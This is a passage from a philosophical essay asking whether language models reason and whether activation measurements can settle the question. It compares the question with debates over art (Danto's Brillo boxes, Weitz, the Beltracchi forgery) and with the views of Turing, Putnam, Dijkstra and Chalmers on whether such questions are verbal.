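Here $d$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model gives "splonky" a probability of 97% in the argument about Gilfred and 90% when the name is changed to Mabel, with the remainder going to one other word each time. The distance is 0.07, and $\delta$ has to be at least 0.1 to cover both cases. For a perfectly logical system, both values would be zero. Højer argues that training only makes the model match its data, so any logic in its output is a statistical regularity picked up from the text,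 with no guarantee of consistency. The paper concludes that researchers should speak of "inference" instead of reasoning.

The Markov description can't support this conclusion, because a Markov process can apply rules of logic. If the theorem-proving program's state is the list of statements it has proved so far, its next statement depends only on that list. The program is therefore a Markov process, though one without any randomness, and it applies an explicit rule of logic at every step. A person may be a Markov process too, if the state includes everything about their brain and surroundings and the laws of physics make what happens next depend only on that state.

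$\kappa$ gives the probability of each output given each input, but leaves out how the system computes the output. A device that looks up the answer to 17 × 24 and one that multiplies can have the same $\kappa$. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that one can convert a circuit of elementary operations into a neural network that mirrors it part by part, and notes that there are ways to convert such networks into transformers. This shows only that a network *could* contain a logical mechanism. Wu and colleagues' experiment with chains of assignments is evidence that training can produce a systematic one, at least in a small model.

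Højer might reply that the point was the lack of any guarantee. Nothing in a language model's training ensures that $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are zero, and measuring them would be worthwhile. But they aren't zero for people either, because people accept bad arguments more readily when they like the conclusion. A definition of reasoning that requires perfect consistency would therefore exclude everyone. If a fair degree of consistency is enough, then whether a given model reasons depends on how consistent it is, which the Markov description doesn't show.

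Replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", as proposed, would not end the dispute either. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers use the two words interchangeably, and Boghossian's taking condition is a condition on inference. Statisticians use "inference" in a less demanding sense, and nobody doubts that language models make inferences in that sense.

### Starting from what models plainly do

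Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended the opposite conclusion in 2025. As Millière and Buckner report it, their argument starts from how people ordinarily describe chatbots. People constantly and sincerely say that a chatbot answered their question, and they are good at recognising answers, so we have a strong initial reason to think that it did answer. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something that understands the question and has beliefs and intentions. So whatever justifies us in saying that the chatbot answered also justifies us in attributing understanding, beliefs and intentions to it. Goldstein and Levinstein contrast this with their own method, which starts from theories of the mind and checks whether models satisfy them.

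Rothschild is similarly confident that language models make inferences. He points out that even a model that answered questions by repeating passages from its training text would have to solve an extremely difficult inference problem to choose the right passage.

A sceptic can reply with Shanahan's example that people also say a phone "thinks" they are in the car park. Shanahan considers such talk harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell a mail server to try harder. But people do tell chatbots to try harder, and it often works, so by that test talk about chatbots is more than a figure of speech.

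Gottlieb and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that a system can have an ability that requires inference without itself making the inference. Seeing, for example, requires the visual system to infer the shapes of objects from ambiguous patterns of light, but we don't usually say that a person infers anything when they see a chair. Similarly, in Rothschild's example, the choice of passage might be an inference made by some part of the model and not by the model itself. It is unclear what this distinction means for a language model, which may have no equivalent of the person as distinct from the visual system.

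Cappelen and Dever also argue that studies of a model's internals are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. Friedman and Duede describe their thought experiment, in which a "Chomsky module" constrains the brain's behaviour without being part of its neural circuits. Recording neurons would never reveal the module, but nobody could explain that behaviour without it.

We probably don't need to look inside a system before we can reasonably describe it as answering or reasoning, since we describe one another that way without looking. But what we found inside could still change our minds, as it would if we found a table of stored replies. Measuring activations therefore has a more modest role than proving that a model reasons. It can reveal a process that would defeat our ordinary grounds for saying that the model reasons, though in the Dallas case it revealed an intermediate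 step instead.

The five accounts call for different measurements:

| Account | Measurements that bear on it | What they leave undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Probes and swaps for intermediate results; tests of whether one procedure handles different contents | Which causal role counts as reasoning, and how the states arose |
| Taking condition | A search for a state that represents support, and interventions on it | Whether the model appreciates the support or the state is merely another cause |
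| Rule-following | Analysis of the circuit; tests on longer inputs | Which of the model's answers are mistakes |
| Interpretive | Predictions of behaviour; the length of the program that translates activations into steps | Which of two equally predictive descriptions is true, though Dennett would say neither is truer |
| Normative and social | Checks on whether the reasons a model gives match the process it used | Whether anyone holds the model to what it says |

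## The comparison with judging a painting by its wavelengths

If whether a model reasons depends partly on how people treat it, researchers could record everything inside the model and still lack some of the facts they need. People sometimes make a similar point by comparing the model to a painting. You could measure the wavelengths of the light coming from every part of a painting and still not be able to tell from the measurements whether it is art. Likewise, they argue, you can't tell from a record of a model's activations whether it reasons.

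This sounds like a single argument, but measuring the light might fail for several different reasons, and they have different consequences for activation tracking.

The measurements might describe the painting at the wrong level. A digital photograph of a portrait is a long list of numbers, none of them labeled "nose". The numbers still determine whether the portrait has a nose, and software can find it. If reasoning is like the nose, the measurements already contain the information researchers need, and they need a better way to describe it.

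Measuring the light might also be unable to settle the question. A perfect counterfeit banknote has the same ink and paper as a real one, and is counterfeit because of who printed it. Examining the note more closely wouldn't help identify it, but visiting the printer would. If reasoning is like this, researchers need facts about a model's history or surroundings as well as its activations.

Perhaps no measurement can settle whether an object is art. Two people who know everything about the object, including who made it and why, might still disagree. If reasoning is like this, more evidence, from activations or anywhere else, won't settle whether a language model reasons.

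### Two boxes that look the same

In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited plywood boxes painted to look like cartons of Brillo scouring pads. The philosopher Arthur Danto asked why these were art when the cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. In *The Artworld* (1964), he answered that seeing something as art requires "an atmosphere of artistic theory, a knowledge of the history of art". He thought the same boxes could not have been art fifty years earlier, because no theory of art at the time allowed for them.

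One can state the argument precisely. Let $R(x, y, \lambda)$ be the share of light of wavelength $\lambda$ that an object reflects at the point $(x, y)$ on its surface. Suppose a rule $V$ takes this whole record and returns "art" or "not art". If Warhol's box and the carton reflect light in exactly the same way, then

$$R_{\text{Warhol}} = R_{\text{carton}} \;\Rightarrow\; V(R_{\text{Warhol}}) = V(R_{\text{carton}}).$$

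But only one of the two is art, so the rule gets one of them wrong. No other rule based only on wavelengths could classify both correctly, because it would receive the same input for each.

In reality, Warhol's boxes were wooden and the company's were cardboard, so an instrument that detects wood would have sorted them perfectly. Danto answers that the company could switch to plywood without producing art, and Warhol could have made his art from cardboard. If both switched, the instrument would get every box wrong. A probe can fail in the same way if all its training examples of one kind happen to share a property unrelated to what the researchers were looking for.

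Danto also imagines a philistine called Testadura, who looks at a white oblong with a black line across it and protests that he sees only paint. Danto agrees that this is all anyone can see. If Testadura had missed the nose in a portrait, a friend could point to it, but here he "has overlooked nothing", and no detail would change his mind. So if Danto is right, a better description of the light would not settle whether the object is art, because the deciding facts are partly outside it. According to Books & Ideas, Danto wanted to build history into the definition of art without making the definition purely extrinsic.

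In another of Danto's examples, two painters decorate a science library with murals called *Newton's First Law* and *Newton's Third Law*, and both paint a black horizontal line on a white background. The first painter says the line is the path of a particle that no force acts on, and the second says it is the edge where two masses press against each other. The second picture therefore shows two rectangles and the first shows none, although the paint is the same.

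Activations may be similar in this respect. Claude's "Texas" features presumably represent Texas because Claude learned from text about Texas. Suppose people on a distant planet had written the same words about a different place with that name. A model trained there could have identical activations that represented the other place. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the meanings of people's words similarly depend on their surroundings. But both models would get from a city to its state and from there to the capital by the same steps, and it is hard to see why only one of them would be reasoning. So what a model's activations represent could depend on its history even if whether it reasons does not.

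Danto's argument depends on two physically matching objects, only one of which is art. To apply it to language models, someone has to describe two systems with the same weights, and so the same activations on every input, only one of which reasons. Philosophers who think representations must arise through a selection process can compare a trained model with a copy whose weights arose by chance. Those who think a reasoner must be accountable to other people can compare a model whose users hold it accountable for what it says with a copy running unattended. Anyone who thinks reasoning consists in how a system's internal states produce one another will deny that such a pair exists. Danto's Brillo box example can't settle this disagreement because it is only evidence about art.

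### Putting something forward as art

The philosopher George Dickie later expanded Danto's idea into the institutional theory of art, according to Hyperallergic's *An Illustrated Guide to Arthur Danto’s "The End of Art"*. In Dickie's version from the 1970s, a work of art is, roughly, an artefact that someone acting on behalf of the artworld (people such as artists, critics and curators) has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. *The Institutional Theory of Art* traces the institutional theory back to Danto's essay, but points out that for Danto it is art theory that makes Warhol's boxes art.

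On Dickie's account, a decision makes something art, but whether anyone made that decision is an ordinary fact. Marriage is similar. Two people are married because of what they and an official once did, and a neighbour who thinks they are single is mistaken. So a category can depend on people's decisions without each of us being free to decide what belongs in it.

An institutional theory of reasoning, like Dickie's theory of art, would be hard to accept. It would imply that a model reasons if someone with the right standing in the AI industry has put it forward as a reasoner. Companies have sold "reasoning models" for years, but hardly anyone on either side of the debate thinks the name settles the question, so people evidently don't use "reasoning" the way Dickie thinks they use "art".

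### Deciding whether to extend a word

Before Danto, Morris Weitz took a more radical position, arguing in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics* (1956) that art has no defining properties. He borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that card games resemble board games in some ways and ball games in others, but that no single feature makes them all games.

Weitz called "art" an open concept because artists keep producing new kinds of work, and people then have to decide whether the word covers them. *Finnegans Wake*, for example, resembles earlier novels in some ways but not others. In Weitz's view, no fact about the book settles whether it is a novel, and readers face a "decision problem". Their decision need not be arbitrary, since the similarities and differences give them reasons for and against extending the word "novel" to the book. Weitz adds that people sometimes call something a work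 of art to describe it and sometimes to praise it.

If "reasoning" is also an open concept, tracking activations can still help someone decide how far to extend the word, because it can reveal similarities and differences between models and people that nobody could find from a model's answers. For example, Claude gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, as many people would, but it doesn't add 36 and 59 the way schools teach.

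Weitz also allows people to close a concept for a particular purpose. "Tragedy" is open, but "surviving Greek tragedy" covers a fixed set of plays, so a critic can list what they have in common. The mistake is to present that list as the definition of tragedy in general. Researchers can close "reasoning" in the same way, by defining it for one experiment as, say, working out an intermediate result and using it. Measurements can then settle whether a model reasons in that sense. The finding becomes misleading when someone repeats it without the definition. In the text of one summary of Anthropic's research, Claude 3.5 Haiku "appeared to take reasoning steps", but the headline is *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. A reader could accept all the experimental results and still ask what makes a step a reasoning step.

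Maurice Mandelbaum thought Weitz had given up on definitions too early. In *Family Resemblances and Generalization concerning the Arts* (1965), he pointed out that someone who shuffles cards, lays them out in piles and turns them over may be playing solitaire or telling fortunes. The movements can be very similar, but only solitaire is a game. Similarly, people who look alike belong to the same family only if they share ancestors, and ancestry is not a facial feature. Games might all share a purpose, and works of art might all share some relation to their makers and audiences, even if they have no visible feature in common. *Doing justice to traditional aesthetic theories* (2002) describes this as perhaps the chief objection to Weitz. If the objection succeeds, what looked like a decision may depend on a fact Weitz did not consider.

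The card example is a better comparison for reasoning than the Brillo boxes, because it also concerns an activity. A film of the cards alone could not show whether the person was playing, because that depends on the person's purpose, but a good enough recording of their brain might. If a language model has anything like a purpose while it works on a problem, its activations are the obvious place to look for it, unless having a purpose also depends on history or on other people.

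### A forged Campendonk

The comparison can also make physical measurement seem less useful than it is. In 2006, Wolfgang Beltracchi's forgery *Red Picture with Horses* passed as a 1914 painting by the German expressionist Heinrich Campendonk that had resurfaced after decades. According to DW's *Fake masterpieces* (2010), art experts were elated, and the Cologne auction house Lempertz soon put it up for sale.

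Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014), in *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen kunsttechnologischer Untersuchungen*, explain how technical examination exposed the picture. The examiners used X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make the atoms in the paint emit X-rays at wavelengths that differ from one element to another. They found titanium at many of the 50 points they measured, which suggested the pigment titanium white. The method identifies elements but not compounds, so they also took small samples and used X-ray diffraction to identify the crystals. The white was rutile, a form of titanium dioxide that chemists first synthesised in 1938. Examination with a microscope and ultraviolet light helped to rule out that the titanium was only in later retouching, so the picture could not date from 1914.

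Measuring wavelengths exposed the forgery, though they were wavelengths of X-rays rather than visible light. Beltracchi told The Art Newspaper (2018) that he had no zinc white that day and used a ready-made white that contained a little undeclared titanium.

The titanium's location affects how strongly it suggests forgery. *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi* (Michalska, 2012) reports a lecture by Nicholas Eastaugh, a scientist who had analysed the picture, and places the pigment in a painted sketch on the back. If it had been only there, someone might have added the sketch to a genuine painting years later. The readings that Blumenroth and colleagues describe are better evidence because they come from all over the picture. Similarly, a probe may decode information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer.

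The titanium ruled out the painting's claimed date but not the painter, because Campendonk lived until 1957 and could have used rutile white himself in his last two decades. Tree rings gave further evidence of forgery. They showed matches between the wood in supposed works by Campendonk, Max Pechstein, Fernand Léger and André Derain, who are unlikely to have used wood from the same tree. Beltracchi also confessed. A clean result doesn't prove that a painting is genuine, either. X-ray fluorescence found nothing suspicious in two of Beltracchi's other forgeries, and the examiners needed other methods to find an artificial patina and a modern blue pigment.

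Each step has a counterpart in the experiments on how Claude answers the question about Dallas:

| Step | *Red Picture with Horses* | Claude and the capital of Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Take a measurement | X-ray fluorescence detects titanium | Researchers record the activations and calculate which features influence which |
| Identify what they have found | Diffraction shows that it is rutile | The researchers see when certain features are active and name them "Texas" |
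| Rule out an irrelevant source | The titanium is not only in retouching | Swapping in "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", so the features are not idle |
| Add a premise from elsewhere | Rutile white did not exist before 1938 | A single stored answer would have no intermediate state to swap |
| Draw a conclusion | The picture does not date from 1914 | Claude did not rely only on a single stored answer |
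| Question still open | Is it art? | Is this reasoning? |

In both cases, the measurements support a definite conclusion only when combined with a premise from outside them. For the painting, that premise is the date rutile white was introduced. It comes from the history of the chemical industry, and anyone can check the records.

The two questions in the last row differ because only the one about reasoning has a serious candidate for a rule that would settle it. Many people would accept that a system reasons if it works out an intermediate result and uses it to reach an answer, though this rule may be wrong. No pigment could show whether a painting is art, and nobody has proposed a rule by which one could.

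Whether the forgery is art remains open even though everyone now agrees about its origin. Beltracchi composed a new painting to fit the title of a lost work. One critic might call it a good expressionist picture with a false name attached, and another might refuse to call anything art if its maker meant to deceive. Both could read the laboratory report without changing their minds. On Dickie's theory it probably is art, since someone presented it for people to appreciate. The same goes for the paintings in Beltracchi's own style that a Munich gallery exhibited in 2015 (DW, *Forger's exhibition*, 2015).

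People should sometimes obtain a measurement before giving a verdict, even if the measurement alone can't settle the matter. A Cologne court held the auction house Lempertz liable to the buyer, who had paid about €2.9 million for the painting. According to Dispute Resolution Germany, the court reasoned that Lempertz should have commissioned a forensic report because its catalogue had attributed the painting to Campendonk without qualification and the records of past ownership were weak. The parties later settled. The same standard seems fair for a confident claim that a language model reasons just as a person does.

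### Where the comparison breaks down

The light a painting reflects comes from the surface of a finished object. The closest counterpart in a language model is the text it produces, including the chain of thought, which, as Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine, "isn't necessarily faithful to what's going on" inside. The model produces that text through its activations, so recording them is more like watching the painter at work.

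Conservators can recover part of the painting process from a finished canvas. Blumenroth and colleagues describe an infrared image of a Campendonk painting from about 1917, which shows that the artist first planned a wide composition with animals, then abandoned it for a tall one. They also found that Campendonk let layers of paint dry before adding more, while Beltracchi worked faster and painted wet on wet. Conservators have to reconstruct the process from such traces, but researchers with access to a model's weights can record every step of its computation.

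If reasoning is a kind of process, as digestion is, then a record of the process is the right evidence. In the 1730s the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that seemed to eat grain, digest it and excrete the remains. The grain stayed in one compartment, and the droppings came from another that someone had filled in advance. Anyone who opened the duck could see that it did not digest, without knowing its history or what audiences thought of it.

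Looking inside the duck settles whether it digests because everyone agrees, at least roughly, that digestion means breaking food down into substances a body can absorb. People agree less about what reasoning is. Nearly everyone would say that Block's lookup machine doesn't reason, but a model that combines several remembered facts is harder to classify. The definition of reasoning is incomplete, but that doesn't mean the deciding facts are outside the model.

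Experimenters can also change a model's activations and observe the effect, which passive measurement of light does not allow. Danto did something similar when he imagined exchanging plywood for cardboard and judged that the boxes' status would stay the same. But his experiment produced only his own judgement, whereas an intervention on a model can change its answer, and people can observe that change whatever they think reasoning is.

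Researchers can even ask a model about a change to its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and tested whether its reports about its own state changed. In some conditions, models reported the insertion and named the concept correctly. A sceptic could suggest that the mechanism behind such reports merely detects that something is unusual, and further interventions can test that hypothesis.

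Interventions don't settle every question about how to describe a model. *J-Space*, a commentary on Anthropic's work on representations that a model is ready to put into words, concludes that the results don't settle whether the model is conscious. Someone could likewise accept what the experiments show about intermediate results and remain undecided about whether the model reasons.

### Which accounts of reasoning the comparison fits

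The painting comparison cannot show by itself that activations are the wrong evidence, because one can compare reasoning with digestion as easily as with art. It reflects a view of reasoning that needs separate support, and how well it fits depends on which account of reasoning is right.

On a functional account, the comparison is right about the level of description but not about where to look. Inferences don't appear in a list of activations, just as noses don't appear in a list of pixel values, but the activations and weights together determine how the model's internal states produce one another. Some functionalists also require reasoning to have a particular history, so they have to look at how the model got its weights. For them, the comparison is also partly right about where to look.

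The comparison fits social accounts of reasoning best. If reasoning requires being recognized as a member of a group whose members ask each other for reasons and hold each other to them, two identical models could differ in whether they reason, just as two identical boxes can differ in whether they are art. Similarly, on Kripke's view of rules, a complete description of an adding machine doesn't determine which of its answers are errors.

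Dennett's account fits the comparison badly. For him, a system reasons if we can predict what it does by treating it as a reasoner. A model's weights determine how it would respond to any input, so two identical models would be equally predictable in the same circumstances, and he could not count only one of them as a reasoner.

The claim that no measurement, inside the model or outside it, could settle the question assumes more than any of these accounts does. It assumes that people could agree on the mechanism, the history and the social setting and still have to decide whether the word applies. Weitz thought this was true of "art" because artists keep making things that nobody foresaw when the word acquired its use. Language models were also unforeseen when "reasoning" acquired its use.

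## Whether the answer is a choice about a word

Long before language models existed, people argued about whether such questions call for a decision. Alan Turing, Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra all doubted that scientists could simply discover whether a machine thinks or is conscious, but they drew quite different conclusions.

### Turing, Putnam and Dijkstra

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people normally use "machine" and "think", it would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong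 as often if a machine took the man's place.

Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would talk about machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction is about language and could come true without anyone learning anything new about thought.

Turing also considered the objection that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but lose the imitation game because what it does is very different from what a person does. He thought the objection very strong, but replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play well. The objection would make no sense if the question of whether machines can think were completely meaningless, so when he called it meaningless he probably meant that it was too unclear to be worth arguing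 about. He also noticed that describing how a machine might do something rarely impresses people who say it never could, because they think any mechanical method is "really rather base". A perfect account of a model's activations will not persuade someone who feels that way that the model reasons.

In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) imagined a robot called Oscar that has the same psychological organisation as a person, so that one psychological theory describes them both. He asked whether Oscar is conscious, meaning whether it has feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits. He rejected arguments that Oscar must be conscious, that Oscar can't be, and that nobody could ever know.

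In one of these arguments, the philosopher Paul Ziff claimed that only living things are conscious, and that something made of gears and wheels is not alive, however it behaves. Putnam answered that engineers might build two robots with the same psychology, one from soft material and one from hardware. He didn't believe the meaning of "alive" forces us to call only the soft one conscious. The dispute has continued, and *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010) defends the claim that only living creatures literally have psychological states.

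Putnam concluded that the question of whether a robot is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". People have to decide whether to treat robots as members of their linguistic community, and until they do, "Oscar is conscious", said of a robot named Oscar, is neither true nor false. Putnam preferred to extend the word "conscious" to robots. He thought that refusing because of what a robot's body is made of was as silly as discriminating by skin colour. A commentator at the same symposium thought him "too ready to give robots the vote".

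Putnam stipulated that Oscar's psychology has the same organisation as a person's. Much of the disagreement about language models is over whether the same is true of them, and people need evidence about a model's internal process to settle that. So even if Putnam was right, some of the measuring has to come before the decision about the word.

Dijkstra (1984) said that whether machines can think is "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim" in *The threats to computing science*, a lecture he gave in Austin that November. People often misquote "relevant" as "interesting". He was complaining that pioneers like Turing had left computing scientists confused about what their subject was. In *Computing Science*, he called describing machines as if they were people a symptom of professional immaturity.

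The Russian verb *plavat'* covers what both fish and ships do, so Russian speakers can use it for submarines. English speakers don't normally say that submarines swim, but neither group is wrong about submarines. If "reason" is like "swim", two people who disagree about whether a model reasons may differ only in how they use the word.

Turing wanted to ask a clearer question, Putnam thought people had to make a decision and could have good reasons for it, and Dijkstra thought computing scientists should work on something else. Dijkstra's comparison with submarines is the least convincing for language models, because engineers know how a submarine moves, but nobody knows in much detail how a model finds a proof. People who argue about whether a model reasons may therefore also disagree about what it does.

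### Banning the word

One way to find out whether a disagreement is about a word is to stop people from using that word. Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps to the opposite side, always facing him. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means getting behind it. Once the people arguing separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

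Chalmers proposes a test for whether a dispute is only about a word. The two sides stop using the disputed word and its obvious synonyms, then try to state something they still disagree about whose resolution would help settle the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was probably verbal. The result applies only to those two people, because another pair with different beliefs could have a real disagreement about the same sentence.

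The dispute between Bubeck and Kambhampati is only partly about the word "reason". If neither side could use the word, the two engineers who agree about every voltage in a calculator would have nothing left to dispute, but Bubeck and Kambhampati could still disagree about whether a model would find the same proof if someone replaced its written steps with irrelevant ones, or about how well it would do on problems unlike any in its training text.

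Here are four claims that people might make instead of "the model reasons":

| Claim | What could settle it | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| It computes intermediate results and uses them | Changing an intermediate result and checking whether the answer changes to match | Little, for a given problem |
| It applies a rule to new cases | Tests on cases absent from its training, and analysis of the circuit | How new the cases must be, and how many mistakes are too many |
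| It changes its conclusion when a premise is removed | Removing the premise and comparing the answers | Whether it changes the conclusion for the right sort of reason |
| It responds to reasons as reasons | No agreed measurement | What would count as doing so |

Researchers have already established the claim about intermediate results for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the capital of Texas. The claim about rules is easiest to test in small models like the one that learned to follow chains of assignments, because the experimenters chose all its training data.

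Testing the claim about premises takes some care. A model that is told that all French cities are in Europe, and that Lyon is a French city, should go on believing that Lyon is in Europe when the first premise disappears, because it knows that anyway. Experimenters can avoid this with invented words. Suppose the prompt contains the sentences "Every dax is blue", "Tam is a dax" and "Tam lives by the sea", and asks whether Tam is blue. Let $p_{\text{irr}}$ be the probability of "yes" after removing the irrelevant sentence about the sea, and $p_{\text{rel}}$ the probability after removing "Every dax is blue". The effect of the premise, beyond the effect of shortening the prompt, is

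$$p_{\text{irr}} - p_{\text{rel}}.$$

If the two probabilities were 0.97 and 0.40, the effect would be the difference, 0.57. This test doesn't require measuring activations, though researchers could also leave the premise in the text and suppress the model's internal representation of it. Requiring a perfect score would be unfair, since people often keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was invented.

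The claim about responding to reasons as reasons breaks the test's rules because it contains the banned word. One could say instead that the model meets Boghossian's taking condition, and look for an internal state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. Philosophers who say that such a state isn't enough may only be able to explain what is missing by using words like "justify" and "ought", which raise the same difficulty.

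That doesn't show that they are arguing about a word. Chalmers allows for an exception when a language has no other words for stating the disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, people who banned it couldn't state their moral disagreements, but they would still have them. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts. The idea that one thing counts in favour of another could plausibly be one of these concepts. If it is, banning "reason" will not dissolve the disagreement about whether a model responds to reasons, and measuring activations may not resolve it either.

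According to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because it accuses people who choose their words carefully of arguing about nothing. Millière and Buckner trace the disputes over language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which would remain even if any one word were dropped. Particular exchanges seem more likely to be verbal than the debate as a whole.

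### Fixing a meaning in advance

Writers can also prevent a verbal dispute by saying what they mean. Rothschild does this when he claims that language models succeed at "domain-general reasoning". He means only that they do more than memorise and regularly make reasonably good inferences across many of the subjects people reason about, such as causes, other people's goals and mathematics. He thinks the claim should be uncontroversial, partly because his standard isn't very high. For example, he asked ChatGPT what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it answered that the roll would move towards the lower side.

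This approach is sensible because someone who thinks that real reasoning requires much more can accept Rothschild's claim and keep their own view. The definition relies on the word "inferences", so a sceptic can ask what counts as an inference instead of what counts as reasoning. But we can read "good inference" as "answer that the given information supports" and test for that without deciding anything about the process that produced the answer.

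A thin definition limits what a writer can conclude. Rothschild wants to learn something about human thought from the success of language models. He argues that language makes general inference manageable because it leaves out so much. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video take up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A system that works with sentences therefore has far fewer possibilities to consider. This explanation would also apply to people if they face a similar problem, even if they solve it differently. The thin definition would not have been enough to show that people and models use the same process.

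### How people use the word

If the question is about how people use the word "reason", researchers could ask them, though Turing scorned the idea. Existing surveys mostly cover related words such as "intelligent" and "think".

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete survey answers from 303 researchers, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. The respondents were recruited through mailing lists and social media, and most were academics. When asked which criteria were relevant to their use of the term "intelligence", 83% chose reasoning, which the survey explained as "logical inference - deductive, abductive etc." When asked which criteria current systems lacked, 59% chose reasoning, the highest share for any of the ten criteria. About 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent.

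We can't conclude that the other 41% think language models reason. Only 53% said that the systems lacked embodiment, which the survey explained as being situated in a physical environment, though a chatbot like ChatGPT surely lacks it. Evidently many people left a box blank without meaning much by it. They were also judging much weaker models than today's.

About 56% of students called the systems intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Yet researchers at different career stages chose largely the same criteria for intelligence. If they meant the same things by those criteria, they disagreed about the systems, not about the meaning of "intelligent". Højer and colleagues say they can't be sure of this, because "reasoning" has no clear definition either and would need its own survey.

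YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports a July 2026 poll of 1,110 American adult citizens. Asked how AI compares with the average person at thinking, 33% said it was better, 29% worse and 25% about the same. For questions that require complex reasoning, 33% said AI was better than people and 28% worse. YouGov asked how well AI thinks, not whether it does, so people who believe it doesn't think at all had no obvious answer to choose.

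Some answers weren't really about AI. In the same poll, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden, and supporters of each party were harsher about the other party's politicians. It is also unclear what respondents meant by "AI". In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked Americans which technology the term first brought to mind, and 29% named chatbots, while 8% named robots or something from science fiction.

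Studies that ask about a particular chatbot avoid that problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more.

Turing's prediction has therefore turned out to be about half right. A pollster can now ask how well AI thinks, and most people will answer. But someone who speaks of machines thinking should still expect to be contradicted. In *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, for instance, the science writer Philip Ball attacks the steady stream of claims that language models think like humans. *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, invited readers to discuss an article by four academics who think that they do, and drew 51 responses.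 Turing's game has not replaced the original question either. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who believe language models have passed the test still deny that the models are intelligent.

### Labels and laws

The name "reasoning model" comes from researchers and companies, and Højer traces its history through the titles and claims of well-known papers. OpenAI's researchers called GPT-3 a "few-shot learner" in 2020. Others then reported that asking a model for a chain of thought "elicits reasoning", and called models "zero-shot reasoners". Companies later applied the word "reasoning" to models trained to write long chains of thought without being asked. Meanwhile, a survey of the research extended it to informal thinking that relies on intuition and experience. A customer can learn from the label that a model writes a lot before it answers, but not much about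 how it arrives at the answer.

Lawmakers use the word "reasoning" too. In recital 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), they wrote that an AI system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". They were distinguishing AI from simpler software, not reporting a finding about transformers. The Act's formal definition of an AI system includes inferring but not reasoning.

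A court case from 1818 shows how a legal category can differ from a scientific one. New York required inspectors to check fish oil and charge a fee. A merchant refused to pay the fee on whale oil, arguing that a whale is not a fish, and a leading naturalist testified for him. The jury sided with the inspector, but the legislature soon exempted whale oil. The jurors had to decide what the law covered, and they could not settle that by learning more about whales.

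How people describe chatbots can show what they mean by "reasoning", but they may also misapply the word because they misunderstand the chatbot. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum reported that people credited even simple chatbots with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". His own program, ELIZA, picked out keywords and turned the user's sentences into questions. Most people would presumably withdraw the description after seeing how it worked. If so, they had been wrong about what the program was doing, and what they meant by "reasoning" did not include keyword matching.

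If people stop calling what a program does "reasoning" when they learn that it only matches keywords, then the word's ordinary meaning depends partly on the process, which is a reason to examine a model's internals. A better survey would first explain what researchers have found about a model, such as the swap from Texas to California, and then ask whether the model had reasoned. If almost everyone who understood the findings gave the same answer, it would be odd to insist that they were all misusing the word. If they split evenly, the ordinary meaning probably doesn't settle the case.

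### Whales and fish

Some philosophers would say that even informed speakers could all be wrong about what counts as reasoning. Reasoning might be a natural kind, like water. Scientists could then discover what it is and correct everyone's use of the word, as biologists did when they persuaded people that whales are not fish.

In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows Linnaeus separated whales from fish because of their lungs and warm blood. On the natural-kind view, Ishmael is mistaken. Chalmers thinks Ishmael and Linnaeus may disagree only about the word. Ishmael uses "fish" for animals that look and live like fish, and Linnaeus uses it for a group that matters to biology.

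The philosopher Hilary Kornblith treats knowledge as a natural kind and says that he is studying knowledge itself, not our concept of it. Chalmers suggests that it would be better to drop the question of what knowledge really is and say what the thing one has found can explain. For reasoning, a researcher might identify the process that lets people solve unfamiliar problems and check whether a language model has it. This keeps most of the appeal of the natural-kind view without an argument about whether that process is really reasoning.

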